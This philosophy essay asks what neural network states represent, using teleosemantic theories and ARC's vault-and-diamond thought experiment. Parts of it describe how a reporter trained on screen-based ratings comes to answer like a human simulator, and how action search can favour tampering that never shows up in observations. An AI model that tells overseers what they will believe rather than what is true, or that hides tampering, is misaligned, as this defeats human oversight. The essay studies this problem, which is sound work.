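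Schulte complains in *How Frogs See the World* (2012) that philosophers often settle this dispute by intuition. He proposes testing theories of content by whether they fit our best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. He argues that Millikan's theory fails this test for the frog because it includes being frog food in the content and leaves out being small, dark and moving.

The objection has some force, because *small, dark, moving thing* helps us predict which inedible things a frog will snap at, while *frog food* doesn't. But even if Schulte is right, the frog's state is still about an object in front of it, because his test changes which property the state represents but not how far away the represented object is.

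Artiga tries to defend *fly* as the content by adding a step to Millikan's theory. His example is a set of neurons in dragonflies that respond to small moving targets and guide the insect's flight. Dragonflies catch their targets about 95% of the time. Suppose at first that they eat only mosquitoes. Millikan's theory gives a set of properties that helped the dragonflies succeed, such as being a mosquito, small, nutritious and able to fly. Artiga then asks which of these properties best explains why the others occur together.

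He does this by listing every pair in which one property explains another. Being a mosquito explains why the thing is small, why it is nutritious and why it flies. Being small doesn't explain why it is nutritious, and being nutritious doesn't explain why it is small. Being a mosquito explains the most, so the content is *mosquito*. The same rule implies that honeybees that collect water to cool their hive represent water, because being H₂O explains why it is liquid and why it cools things as it evaporates. If only one property mattered to the consumer, such as redness, the extra step doesn't change the content.

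Real dragonflies also eat aphids and leafhoppers, and being a mosquito doesn't explain those cases. Artiga accepts that the content is then *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper*, and so on, which he considers close enough to *bug*.

He also claims that the contents his theory assigns explain behaviour. He says toads snap at bits of cardboard because they falsely represent that there is a fly. This explains why snapping is a mistake, but not why toads snap at cardboard of one shape and ignore another, so I don't think it meets Schulte's test.

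Artiga's step would help the vault's owner if the consumer succeeded only when the stone was hard, bent light strongly and sold for a high price. Being a diamond explains all three, so the state would mean *diamond*, and its response to a glass copy would be an error. But the step only chooses among conditions that the consumer needed. If the consumer needed only an image of a diamond on the screen, the step can't make the state represent the stone itself.

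### Relations that a system exploits

Nicholas Shea's *Consumers Need Information* (2007) raises a different problem, about how correct representation can explain an animal's success. If a state's content is simply whatever its consumer needed, to call the state correct is to say little more than that the conditions for success were met. The frog's need for a fly doesn't explain why there was one in front of it when its tongue shot out. Shea concludes that a state must also carry information about its content. Millikan defended her theory against this objection in a reply published the same year.

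In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea develops a theory that doesn't require a separate consumer for each state. It starts with the task functions of the whole system. These are outcomes that the system produces robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and under varying conditions. A process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must also have stabilised these outcomes, or a designer must have intended them.

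The system's internal parts help achieve these outcomes either because they correlate with something in the world or because relations among them match relations in the world, as when cells in a rat's brain that represent neighbouring places tend to activate one another, which helps the rat plan a route. A part's content comes from whichever of these relations the system exploits.

A part usually correlates with many things, so Shea counts only correlations that explain the network's success without relying on a further correlation. Suppose a network's task is to sound an alarm when the diamond is gone. The camera unit's correlation with the image helps with this task only because the image correlates with the diamond. The unit's correlation with the diamond explains success directly, so the unit represents the diamond. If the task is instead to describe what is on the screen, the correlation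 with the image explains success by itself, and the unit represents the image.

Shea and Millikan agree about many cases but may disagree about a unit that fires at random. Suppose its firing closes a steel cover over the pedestal, and the owner keeps the cover because it has saved the diamond a few times, which it could do only when the diamond was there. On Shea's theory, the unit still doesn't represent the diamond, because its firing carries no information about it. Millikan could perhaps agree, since it is hard to see how a random producer could have the function of matching its state to the diamond, but Shea's theory excludes the case directly.

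His theory also makes it less important to divide a network into producers and consumers, but we have to identify the system's task instead, which can be just as hard.

### What is the consumer in a network?

In an animal, the consumer is often easy to find because it moves a tongue or a leg. A network's activations can have several consumers, some of them outside the network. This matters for the activation vector during a fake feed, when the camera unit fires and the diamond unit does not.

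| Possible consumer | What it does with this vector | What has to be the case for this to succeed | Is it the case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next layer | turns on a unit that repeats earlier footage | the feed is a recording | yes, if the thief plays old footage |
| Output head | forecasts a diamond in the next frame | the next frame will show a diamond | yes, if the fake feed continues |
| Planner that developers kept because it prevented thefts | locks the exits | the thief is still inside | perhaps |
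| Reporter trained on labels from the screen | answers "yes" | the image shows a diamond | yes |
| Reporter trained on labels from vault visits, without fake feeds | answers "yes" | the diamond is there | no |
| Owner who has learned what the units do | calls the police | the diamond is gone | yes |

The vector is the same in every row, but it would be about a recording, a future frame, a thief, an image or a stone, depending on the consumer. It could mean both that the diamond is there and that it is gone.

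On Millikan's theory, however, we can't choose just any consumer. She holds that representations and the reactions to them spread because each suits the other. A fox might learn that the hen's food call is a good sign that chicks are nearby, but helping foxes isn't why hens call. So the call doesn't mean *there are chicks here*, although the fox can use it that way.

A reporter attached to a frozen predictor is in the fox's position, because training shaped the reporter to suit the predictor's vectors without changing the vectors to suit the reporter. The reporter's answers can get content from its own training, but this doesn't give the predictor's vectors new content. An owner who reads the vectors from outside doesn't give them new content either. If the developers also let the reporter's errors change the shared layers, those layers would come to serve the reporter too, and the vectors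 might acquire new content.

The remaining candidates are the consumers that were trained together with the vector. Papineau allows a consumer's purpose to be to produce further representations. In his example, one part of the visual system detects edges and another uses its output to construct representations of whole objects. The edge detector's output represents edges because the second part treats it in ways that suit edges. A neural network's next layer can be a consumer in the same sense.

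A consumer layer's function depends on what the following layers need. Their functions depend on the output head, and its function depends on the training target. So we can't tell what the next layer needs without knowing what the whole network is for. In a predictor, the target is an observation, so the inner consumers seem to need facts about observations rather than about the diamond, even though the diamond helps cause those observations.

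### One state with many readers

In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its results to a running vector that all later layers can read. A single direction in that vector may therefore have many consumers, which could make its content more definite. If later layers use the same direction to estimate a stone's price, predict what it can scratch and describe how it looks, the condition that best serves all three uses may be *diamond*, even though each use alone would allow other contents.

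*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, aims to find such widely used states. Its title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the corresponding part of the language model in a band of intermediate layers. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, quotes a description of its contents as "poised to verbalize". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues find these contents with the Jacobian lens, which measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts.

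Labelling a state by the words it tends to produce helps to show that something downstream uses the state, and roughly for what. But such a label is closer to the directive half of a pushmi-pullyu content than to the descriptive half. If an activation makes the model more likely to say "diamond", we still have to ask what had to be the case for saying "diamond" to succeed. In a test about gems, the condition might be that "diamond" is the expected answer, and in the vault, that the stone is there. An average over contexts combines uses like these, so it can't show what each of them needs. It also measures an effect the state has now, while the state's function depends on which effects training kept it for.

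### What a word2vec vector is about

In a talk summarized in Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to word2vec, a much simpler language model that Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. Word2vec gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, called its embedding. The summary presents word2vec as a base case for neural language models because it has no attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words) and no fine-tuning.

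In one version of word2vec, the network sees the words around a gap and has to predict the missing word. It looks up the embedding of each visible word and averages them into a single vector c. Every word w that could fill the gap has a second vector u(w), and the network gives it the probability

P(w | context) = exp(u(w) · c) / Σ exp(u(k) · c),

where the sum runs over all words k in the vocabulary. (In practice, the program avoids calculating the whole sum.)

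Take a gap in a sentence about a diamond, and suppose that the average c is (2, 0). To keep the example small, let the vocabulary contain only three candidates:

| Candidate word | Vector u | Score u · c | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ring | (1, 0) | 2 | 72% |
| mine | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 27% |
| soup | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1% |

If the missing word is "ring", training moves u(ring) towards c and the other two vectors away from c. It also adjusts the embeddings of the visible words, including "diamond", so that the model gives "ring" a higher probability next time. After training on many sentences, the embedding of "diamond" helps to predict the words that usually occur near "diamond". Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "diamond" and "ruby", end up with similar embeddings.

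In Millikan's terms, the producer of the embeddings is the training procedure together with the table that supplies them when a word appears. The consumer is the part of the network that turns their average into probabilities. Its function, at least as far as training is concerned, is to predict the missing word.

Mallory concludes that word embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations whose descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. If the embedding of "diamond" stayed fixed while every diamond turned to glass overnight, and people went on writing as before, the predictions would be just as good. If people instead began to use "diamond" for a kind of cake, the predictions would get worse, although the stones hadn't changed. So the consumer's success depends on the contexts in which the word appears, not on the stones. The embedding's directive content is presumably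 to make some predictions more likely than others.

On Mallory's view, an embedding is much less informative about the world than its neighbours in the vector space suggest. The embeddings of "diamond" and "ruby" are close together, but on this view they represent facts about how people use the two words, not the fact that both are gems. Most people would find this view natural for word2vec, which receives only text and whose only task is to predict words.

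Mallory also argues that embeddings meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, which require that changes to the representation correspond to changes in what it represents. If a bee changes the direction of its dance, the dance indicates nectar in a different direction. In word2vec, subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". For Mallory, a step like this corresponds to a change in the facts about contexts, such as more occurrences near "she" and fewer near "he".

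The paper separates the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. A direction that distinguishes "king" from "queen" might then represent something more specific than either embedding does. This matters to interpretability researchers because they usually study directions rather than whole vectors. The distinction also raises the question of which parts of a network are vehicles, meaning the things that carry content. Mallory's talk discusses this question and the role of designers' intentions.

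Intentions matter for word2vec because programmers often don't want its predictions. They commonly discard the part of the network that makes the predictions and use the embeddings in another system, for example one that sorts customer complaints. On a historical theory, the embeddings can keep the content they acquired from the discarded consumer. But if the developers designed the embeddings to be useful in other systems, the embeddings may have had another function from the start. And if training on complaints adjusts them further, they acquire a consumer whose success depends on what a customer is unhappy about.

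## Predictors trained only on future observations

Mallory concludes that, because word2vec learns only to predict words, its embedding of a word represents facts about that word's contexts. The vault's predictor likewise learns only to predict video frames. If the same reasoning applies to it, none of its internal states is about the diamond, and the owner would learn only about footage even from a perfect translation of those states.

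### From the training target to the content

The argument has four steps:

1. A state's content is the condition that must hold for its consumer to succeed in the way that explains the consumer's past successes.
2. In a predictor, the consumers turn the state into a forecast of an observation.
3. Training kept these consumers because their forecasts matched the observations that followed.
4. So the condition that must hold is a fact about observations, and the state is about observations rather than diamonds.

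Step 1 is Millikan's theory, so it won't convince anyone who rejects that theory. Neander's causal theory rules out future frames as what the variable represents, but it leaves the current image as a possible content alongside the diamond.

Step 2 is roughly right, but "a forecast" may understate how many predictions depend on the state. A predictor can use the same state to forecast the next frame, a frame an hour later and what a second camera will show. The predictor in ARC's thought experiment also takes in actions, so it has to forecast what the camera would show if a robot arm tried to scratch glass with the stone. A state used for all these forecasts has to capture much more than the similarity between one frame and the next.

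Step 3 follows from how gradient descent works, because the vault affects the updates only through the recorded inputs and targets. The step no longer holds once developers train the same network on human judgements or real-world results.

Step 4 is the weakest. Natural selection kept the frog's tongue reflex because it helped frogs leave offspring, yet the frog's state represents flies, not offspring. For Papineau, a state represents the condition that ensures that a behaviour achieves its purpose. The predictor's behaviour is forecasting a diamond on the screen, and its purpose is to match the next frame. The condition *the next frame will show a diamond* ensures a match, but it only restates the success, as if the frog's state meant *I am about to be fed*. This leaves unexplained which condition in the world made the forecasts correct.

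### Does the explanation include the diamond?

The diamond in the vault stays where it is unless something moves it, and it keeps reflecting light into the camera, so footage that shows the diamond usually still shows it a second later. Without the diamond, the match between successive frames would look like a coincidence. The Normal explanation of good forecasts therefore seems to depend on the diamond, and on Millikan's own theory the camera unit represents it.

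However, the test that favoured the fly over the retinal pattern shows that success here depends on what the feed will show, not on the diamond. The same forecast of a diamond succeeds if the diamond is gone but the fake feed continues, and fails if the diamond is there but someone cuts the cable.

Someone who holds that the variable represents the diamond can answer that a Normal explanation covers only the past cases that account for the consumer's survival. If nobody tampered with the feed during training, every correct forecast of a diamond involved a real diamond. A later forecast that succeeds because of a fake feed would succeed by luck, as Papineau's thirsty monkey did when it found a pool on the way to a dry stream.

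This position is coherent, but it has an odd consequence if the tampering is never revealed. Suppose a thief's feed always shows exactly what a real diamond would have produced. On the defender's view, the camera unit is wrong from then on, even though its error will never cause a wrong forecast. The monkey, by contrast, might not be so lucky at the next dry stream.

Suppose also that such fakes had made up 1% of the training scenes. The successes with fakes would have helped to keep the weights, through the same updates as the successes with diamonds. The simplest explanation of all these successes mentions only what the feed goes on to show. But the frames, and therefore the network, would have been the same with or without the fakes. Whether the network's unit meant *diamond* would then depend on whether the training scenes had included fakes, even though this made no difference to the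 network or its observations.

Even if we accept this consequence, the defender's reply is of limited use to the owner. It makes the camera unit a fallible sign of the diamond, but it does nothing to make the network develop a diamond unit. When the feed is fake, a translator could give the owner a correct translation of the camera unit's state, "the diamond is there", even though that state is false.

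### Prediction as a means to something else

Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to the argument by distinguishing two kinds of function. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and only the text determines whether it succeeds. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. In the vault, the camera unit's proximate function might be to improve forecasts of frames, and its ultimate function might be to track the diamond.

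They think later training is the clearest source of ultimate functions, but they also argue, more controversially, that pre-training can be enough. Pre-training is the first phase, in which a model only predicts text. Text can express the same fact in a huge number of ways. A network could memorise the sequences it has seen, or it could work out which state of affairs lies behind a text and derive the wording from that. The second strategy needs far fewer parameters. For example, if 100 facts can each appear in any of 1,000 phrasings, memorising every combination takes 100,000 entries, while storing facts and phrasings separately takes 1,100.

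Reducing prediction error is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text more efficiently. For data from a structured domain, the best compression tracks the causes that produced the data. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pre-training favours internal states that track these causes, but they limit the claim to domains where prediction gives the right learning signal. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which learned the layout of the board from the moves alone.

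They add that a prompt can set a task about the world. After a few examples that pair colour words with points in a colour space, a model can continue the pattern for new words, and they suggest that it may be optimising for the task it has inferred. In the vault example, such a prompt would pair scenes with statements about the diamond. But if none of the scenes contains a fake feed, the examples fit the task of describing the screen as well as they fit the task of describing the diamond.

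They are more cautious about CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, because they see no obvious pressure on it to track features of the world beyond what the matching requires. Forecasting may well require tracking more than matching does, but one could likewise say that a predictor is under no obvious pressure to track anything beyond what its forecasts require.

If tampering is never revealed, a fake feed always produces the frames that a real diamond would have produced. A separate internal state for fakes would take up capacity without improving any forecast, so compression favours a single state for both. The pressure that leads a network to represent hidden causes therefore also leads it to drop any distinction among causes that the observations don't reveal.

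### Histories with the same future

A theory of optimal prediction makes this exact. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider a process that produces one observation after another. A history is everything observed up to some moment. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if and only if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible sequence of future observations.

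To find the causal states, we can first group the histories by the probabilities they give for the next observation. Then we split each group by the probabilities for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on. In the limit, all the histories in a group give the same probabilities for the whole future.

Under mild statistical assumptions, Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does, and that no other set of states that does so is as simple. An ideal predictor with no spare capacity would therefore keep track of the causal state and nothing else about the past.

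Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in a deliberately weak sense, for the regular succession of one kind of event after another, so a causal state needn't correspond to a single cause. They attach three things to each causal state: a name, the set of histories that lead to it, and the probabilities of its possible futures. None of these refers to objects such as diamonds or thieves. If a diamond and a perfect fake give the same probabilities for future frames, they share a causal state, even if very different processes produce the frames. Conversely, a diamond in a lit vault and a diamond in a vault whose lights are about to fail belong to different causal states.

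The definition doesn't prove that a predictor's states are about observations. Doctors may define a disease by its symptoms before anyone has found the virus that causes it, and the disease's name can still refer to the underlying illness. Similarly, a state defined by the observations that could follow it might be about whatever causes those observations. The theory does determine which distinctions are useful to an ideal predictor. Distinguishing a diamond from a perfect fake isn't useful, because both produce the same observations.

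### What one distinction is worth

Most fakes are imperfect, so it helps to calculate how much a predictor gains by detecting them. Suppose the current frame shows a diamond that is equally likely to be real or from a fake feed. The next frame also shows a diamond with probability 0.99 if the diamond is real and 0.95 if the feed is fake.

A predictor that can't tell the cases apart should forecast a diamond with the average probability, 0.97. A predictor that can tell them apart uses 0.99 or 0.95 as appropriate. With H for entropy in bits, the average saving is

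H(0.97) − ½[H(0.99) + H(0.95)] = 0.1944 − 0.1836 ≈ 0.011 bits per frame.

In the running example, real diamonds outnumber fake feeds by 90 to 1, which makes the saving much smaller. The table adds two fake feeds, one that fails half the time and one that is as steady as a real diamond.

| Chance that the next frame shows a diamond (real / fake) | Bits saved if equally likely | Bits saved at 90 to 1 |
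| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 / 0.50 | 0.279 | 0.024 |
| 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 0.99 / 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

A saving of 0.0006 bits per frame could still matter over many millions of frames. But a network has limited capacity, and using it for anything that saves 0.001 bits per frame, such as predicting the flicker of a lamp, would improve its predictions more. The difference between a diamond and a fake would matter a great deal to the owner even if representing it barely improved the network's predictions.

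In the last row, distinguishing the two cases doesn't improve the prediction at this step, but it may improve later ones. If the fake feed stops at midnight, a predictor that detected the tampering at noon can forecast the change. If all later frames are also the same in both cases, training doesn't favor distinguishing them.

Developers can make this less likely by having the predictor forecast more than the camera feed. A thief who can fool one camera may not be able to fool the scale, the event log and the next day's inspection report as well. Actions also help, since two situations that look alike while nobody touches the stone may look different once the robot arm tries to scratch something with it. But the search procedure in ARC's example picks whichever actions lead to the best-looking footage, so it may favour tampering that never shows up in the observations.

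### Belief states in small transformers

Real networks aren't ideal predictors, so whether they keep the distinctions the theory requires has to be tested. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using small artificial processes called hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random among hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. The network received only the symbols.

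An ideal observer who knows how the machine works still has to infer which hidden state it is in. The observer's belief state is a list η with one probability for each hidden state. After a new symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the updated list

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row i and column j of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new list add up to 1.

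One example is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. After an observer has seen 01, the next symbol must be the random bit, and the one after that must be 0. After 10, the observer can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. The next symbol is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has only a 25% chance of being 0. The two histories therefore give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the symbol after that.

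Two histories can give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. A network trained only to predict the next symbol still benefits from distinguishing such histories, because it will have to predict the later symbols too. Recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next, provably must distinguish them to make the best possible predictions. A transformer can access earlier symbols directly, so Shai and colleagues treat the claim that transformers also distinguish them as a hypothesis.

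One experiment used a transformer trained on Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three symbols. The possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer to the belief states recovered this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and still appeared when the regression was fitted to only 20% of the data. Shuffling the belief states among the inputs removed it.

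Another process repeatedly generates two random bits, then a third that indicates whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). This result required combining activations from all layers, because the final layer had lost some of the distinctions between belief states.

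These experiments are good evidence that networks trained on the next observation can keep information about much later ones. They don't show that the networks represent the hidden states of the machine as such, because infinitely many hidden Markov models produce the same sequences. Shai and colleagues expect a network to match the smallest of these models.

A model of the vault could treat "real diamond" and "perfect fake" as separate hidden states that lead to identical future observations. If real diamonds outnumber fakes by 90 to 1, an ideal observer who sees a diamond image always assigns 98.9% to the first state and 1.1% to the second. Each state's probability is therefore a fixed fraction of the probability of a merged state that combines the two. A linear regression could recover the probability of a real diamond perfectly from a network that represented only the merged state.

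The experiments also used only models with three to five hidden states, and they didn't test whether the networks use the belief states to make their forecasts. A hand-built transformer solves the task with the three bits perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. So training tends to produce the linear pattern, but good prediction doesn't require it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked at how a one-layer transformer computes belief states for Mess3. Bayes' rule processes the symbols one after another, whereas the attention mechanism reads all the earlier symbols at once. They found that attention approximates Bayes' rule by starting from the average probability of each hidden state S and adding a separate correction for each earlier symbol z:

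P(S) + Σ [P(S | z) − P(S)].

The correction for a symbol shrinks with its distance from the current position. In one network, it fell to 55% of its previous size with each step back. The rest of the layer then turned the sum into something close to the true belief state.

The intermediate sum also formed a fractal, but a different one from that of the belief states. Such a sum may not be a valid probability. If three symbols would each, on its own, raise the probability of a state from 1/3 to 0.6, and the three increases are added to 1/3 without shrinking, the total exceeds 1. So even when a network's later activations closely match an ideal observer's beliefs, it would be wrong to interpret its earlier activations in the same way.

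### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

The argument from pre-training assumes that a network that learns to predict well also tends to learn about hidden causes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this assumption with simulated planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on ten million sequences, each giving the positions of the sun and planets in one solar system at regular intervals. Its forecasts for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

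In Newton's theory, the future positions depend on a state that includes masses, velocities and relative positions, and the force between a planet and the sun is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had picked up anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on a planet. They first used orbits from our own solar system and gave the network the true force for 1% of the points. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

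Next they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five didn't include the distance. When the program was run on the predictions of a comparison model with access to the true state, it found the correct law for every sample.

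Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned a patchwork of rules that don't carry over to new tasks. This is evidence that accurate forecasts don't guarantee knowledge of hidden causes. But the theory of causal states predicts part of the failure. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, because a heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move. Two planets with very different masses can therefore have almost the same past and future positions, although the forces on them are very different.

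This doesn't justify the formulas that leave out distance, which does affect the path. The network might still contain information about distance, but in a form that a little further training can't easily use to predict force. The experiment is better evidence of what a network carries over to a new task than of what information it contains.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with networks that had learned to predict moves in simple worlds. In one, an agent steps left, steps right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. Every move is legal except at the ends of the line, where one is illegal, so the legal moves alone don't distinguish the positions in between. They gave each position a random label, trained the networks further on a few labelled examples, and checked how the networks labelled new ones. The networks confused positions with the same legal moves more often than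 positions with different legal moves.

The same thing happened with Othello. A network trained to reconstruct the board often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. Boards that allow the same next moves can lead to different legal moves later in the game, so an ideal predictor would have to distinguish them. Earlier experiments with probes and interventions did find the board represented inside Othello-GPT. A network can therefore contain a distinction and use it for its original task, but fail to use it when learning a new task from a few examples.

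Training a reporter on a predictor's internal states is a new task of this kind. If the training scenes don't settle how to treat a fake camera feed, the reporter may group scenes by what the camera will show next, as a human simulator would.

### When the facts change and the text doesn't

A language model that has only received text is in a similar position to the vault's predictor. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls this the text-boundedness challenge. He considers theories on which internal states represent things as a map does, by mirroring the relations among those things.

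Researchers have found many such matches. For example, in some language models, the colour words "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" produce activation vectors whose similarities partly match the similarities between the colours. But people also tend to use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the match with the colours may be a side effect of a match with patterns in text.

For Williams, the match that matters is the one that explains the model's success at its task. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

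To decide between these tasks, Williams follows Shea and looks at what stabilised the model's behaviour in the past. Pre-training stabilised the answer "Warsaw" because the word came next in the training text. It would have reinforced the most probable continuation even if that continuation had been false. So a model with no further training has the task of producing probable text. The Polish case resembles tampering that is never revealed, since in both the facts change while the record stays the same.

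This doesn't settle what every internal state represents, because a model could use facts about the world as an intermediate step. Williams imagines a model that continues a text by someone who is bad at geography. Such a model might start with the real capital and then change it to a likely mistake. The vault's predictor could likewise compute where the stone is before predicting what a camera with a dirty lens would show. A state used in this intermediate step could be about the stone, even though the model outputs only a frame. But a model could also go straight from the word "Poland" to "Warsaw" because the two often occur together.

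Some evidence suggests that later layers respond to the relation between a country and its capital. Williams discusses a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick in which language models turned a country's name into its capital by adding a particular vector. In prompts about other countries, adding the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" often produced the right capital or made it more likely, though it had no effect in 37% of cases. This shows that the models use a relation between internal states, but that relation could match either the geography or the text.

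Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on the real relations between countries and capitals or on the statistics of the words. Researchers would edit a layer's activations once to match the real relations more closely, and once to match the word statistics. If the first edit improves the model's predictions more than the second, the model relies on the real relations. For a model with only pre-training, the right measure of improvement is how well it predicts text, whether or not the text is true.

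A 2023 study by Chen and colleagues came close to this. They edited two language models' activations for city names, and moving these away from a city's real coordinates made the models worse at identifying its country. Williams points out that Chen's team scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text, and didn't make the corresponding edit for word statistics.

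His experiment is possible only where the facts differ from the patterns in the text. For instance, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, Canberra. In the vault, researchers could compare edits towards "the diamond is there" with edits towards "the image shows a diamond", but only if the two situations sometimes lead to different frames. If the tampering never shows in a frame, neither edit can improve the forecasts more than the other.

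## Training on human judgements and on results in the world

After pre-training, developers usually train a language model further on people's judgements of its answers. They also train some networks on whether an action worked. The argument that a predictor's states are about observations assumed that training kept the consumers of those states because they helped match observations. That assumption may be false for states shaped by later training.

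### Rewarding true answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument for content about the world on this later phase, called post-training. It typically includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses to instructions, and preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network called the reward model learns to predict people's preferences. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

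Their worked example uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. It starts with a model that follows instructions reasonably well but that nobody has trained specifically for accuracy. Judges rank pairs of answers by a single standard, which is how much truth and how little falsehood each contains. If A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, DPO reduces

L = −log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]).

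Here π(A) is the probability the model now gives to A, π₀(A) is the probability it gave before tuning, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose a model that monitors the vault gives "The diamond is there" and "The diamond is gone" a probability of 0.5 each. With β = 1 and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69. If the judge prefers "there" and the model's probability for that answer rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11. If the judge prefers "gone", the same change raises the loss to 2.30.

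Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tuning a model on human judgements preserves internal states because of how they relate to the facts. The judges prefer true answers, so a state that carries information about the facts persists because it helps the model give such answers. The state thereby acquires the function of tracking those facts, and it misrepresents them when it doesn't match them. A model that sometimes invents things can still have states about the world if training selected those states for the information they carry.

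They limit the claim to domains where the tuning emphasised accuracy. But they suggest that other common standards, such as helpfulness, also depend on the world, since advice on fixing a dripping tap is helpful only if the tap stops dripping.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) treats fine-tuning as further training in token prediction, so that language models learn to predict tokens "from start to finish". This describes instruction tuning well, because the model learns to continue a given text. It describes DPO less well, because the DPO formula compares two answers and contains no text that the model has to match, and a judge could prefer the less probable answer.

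Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd for a "relatively marginal procedure" to determine whether a model has content, since pre-trained models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performance and content are separate matters, because many simple organisms have states with content and a complex system might do impressive things without any.

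The reply seems right, but the limited reach of preference tuning still matters, because tuning can give a function only to states that affect the ranked answers. If the judges only compare answers about diamonds, a unit that tracks a lamp's flicker keeps whatever function pre-training gave it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state's content also depends on the model's actual training history. They imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a model that was also preference-tuned. They hold that the states that get their content from the tuning in the second model lack that content in the first.

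### Facts or beliefs about the facts

The DPO formula contains the probabilities of two answers and a record of which one the judge preferred. The facts affect the formula only through that record, which depends on what the judge believed. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges views like Coelho Mollo and Millière's by appealing to the history of selection that teleosemantics requires. It concludes that the activation vectors and features of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them "toward human beliefs" that people express in texts and in their annotations of the model's outputs.

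Two cases support the claim about fine-tuning. If the judges never make a mistake, their beliefs match the facts in every training case, so the rankings don't favour a state that tracks the facts over one that tracks the judges' beliefs. If the judges sometimes make mistakes, the rankings favour the state that tracks their beliefs. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the judges rank answers by truth alone, so the first case applies and the rankings don't distinguish between the two states.

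In Williams's imaginary case, Poland moves its capital to Kraków. If the judges haven't heard the news, they prefer the answer "Warsaw", and preference tuning strengthens the same false answer that pre-training did.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) holds that language models can access truths about the world only through the people who supply the training data and feedback, and that people can easily distort these truths. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that the models get their connection to the world from human raters. On this view, teleosemantics gained its credibility from explaining organisms selected for feeding and fleeing, and it explains much less about systems selected for producing adequate language.

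In the running example, facts and beliefs differ only in the 1% of scenes with a fake feed. The table shows how often each unit agrees with the answer that training rewards.

| Source of the rewarded answer | Camera unit | Diamond unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters who see only the image | 100% | 99% |
| The same raters, told to reward only true answers | 100% | 99% |
| Someone opens the vault and looks | 99% | 100% |
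| Any of these, without fake feeds | 100% | 100% |

Raters who judge from the screen therefore score the camera unit higher, and a reporter trained on their ratings learns to answer as the human simulator does. Raters who open the vault and look inside give the opposite scores.

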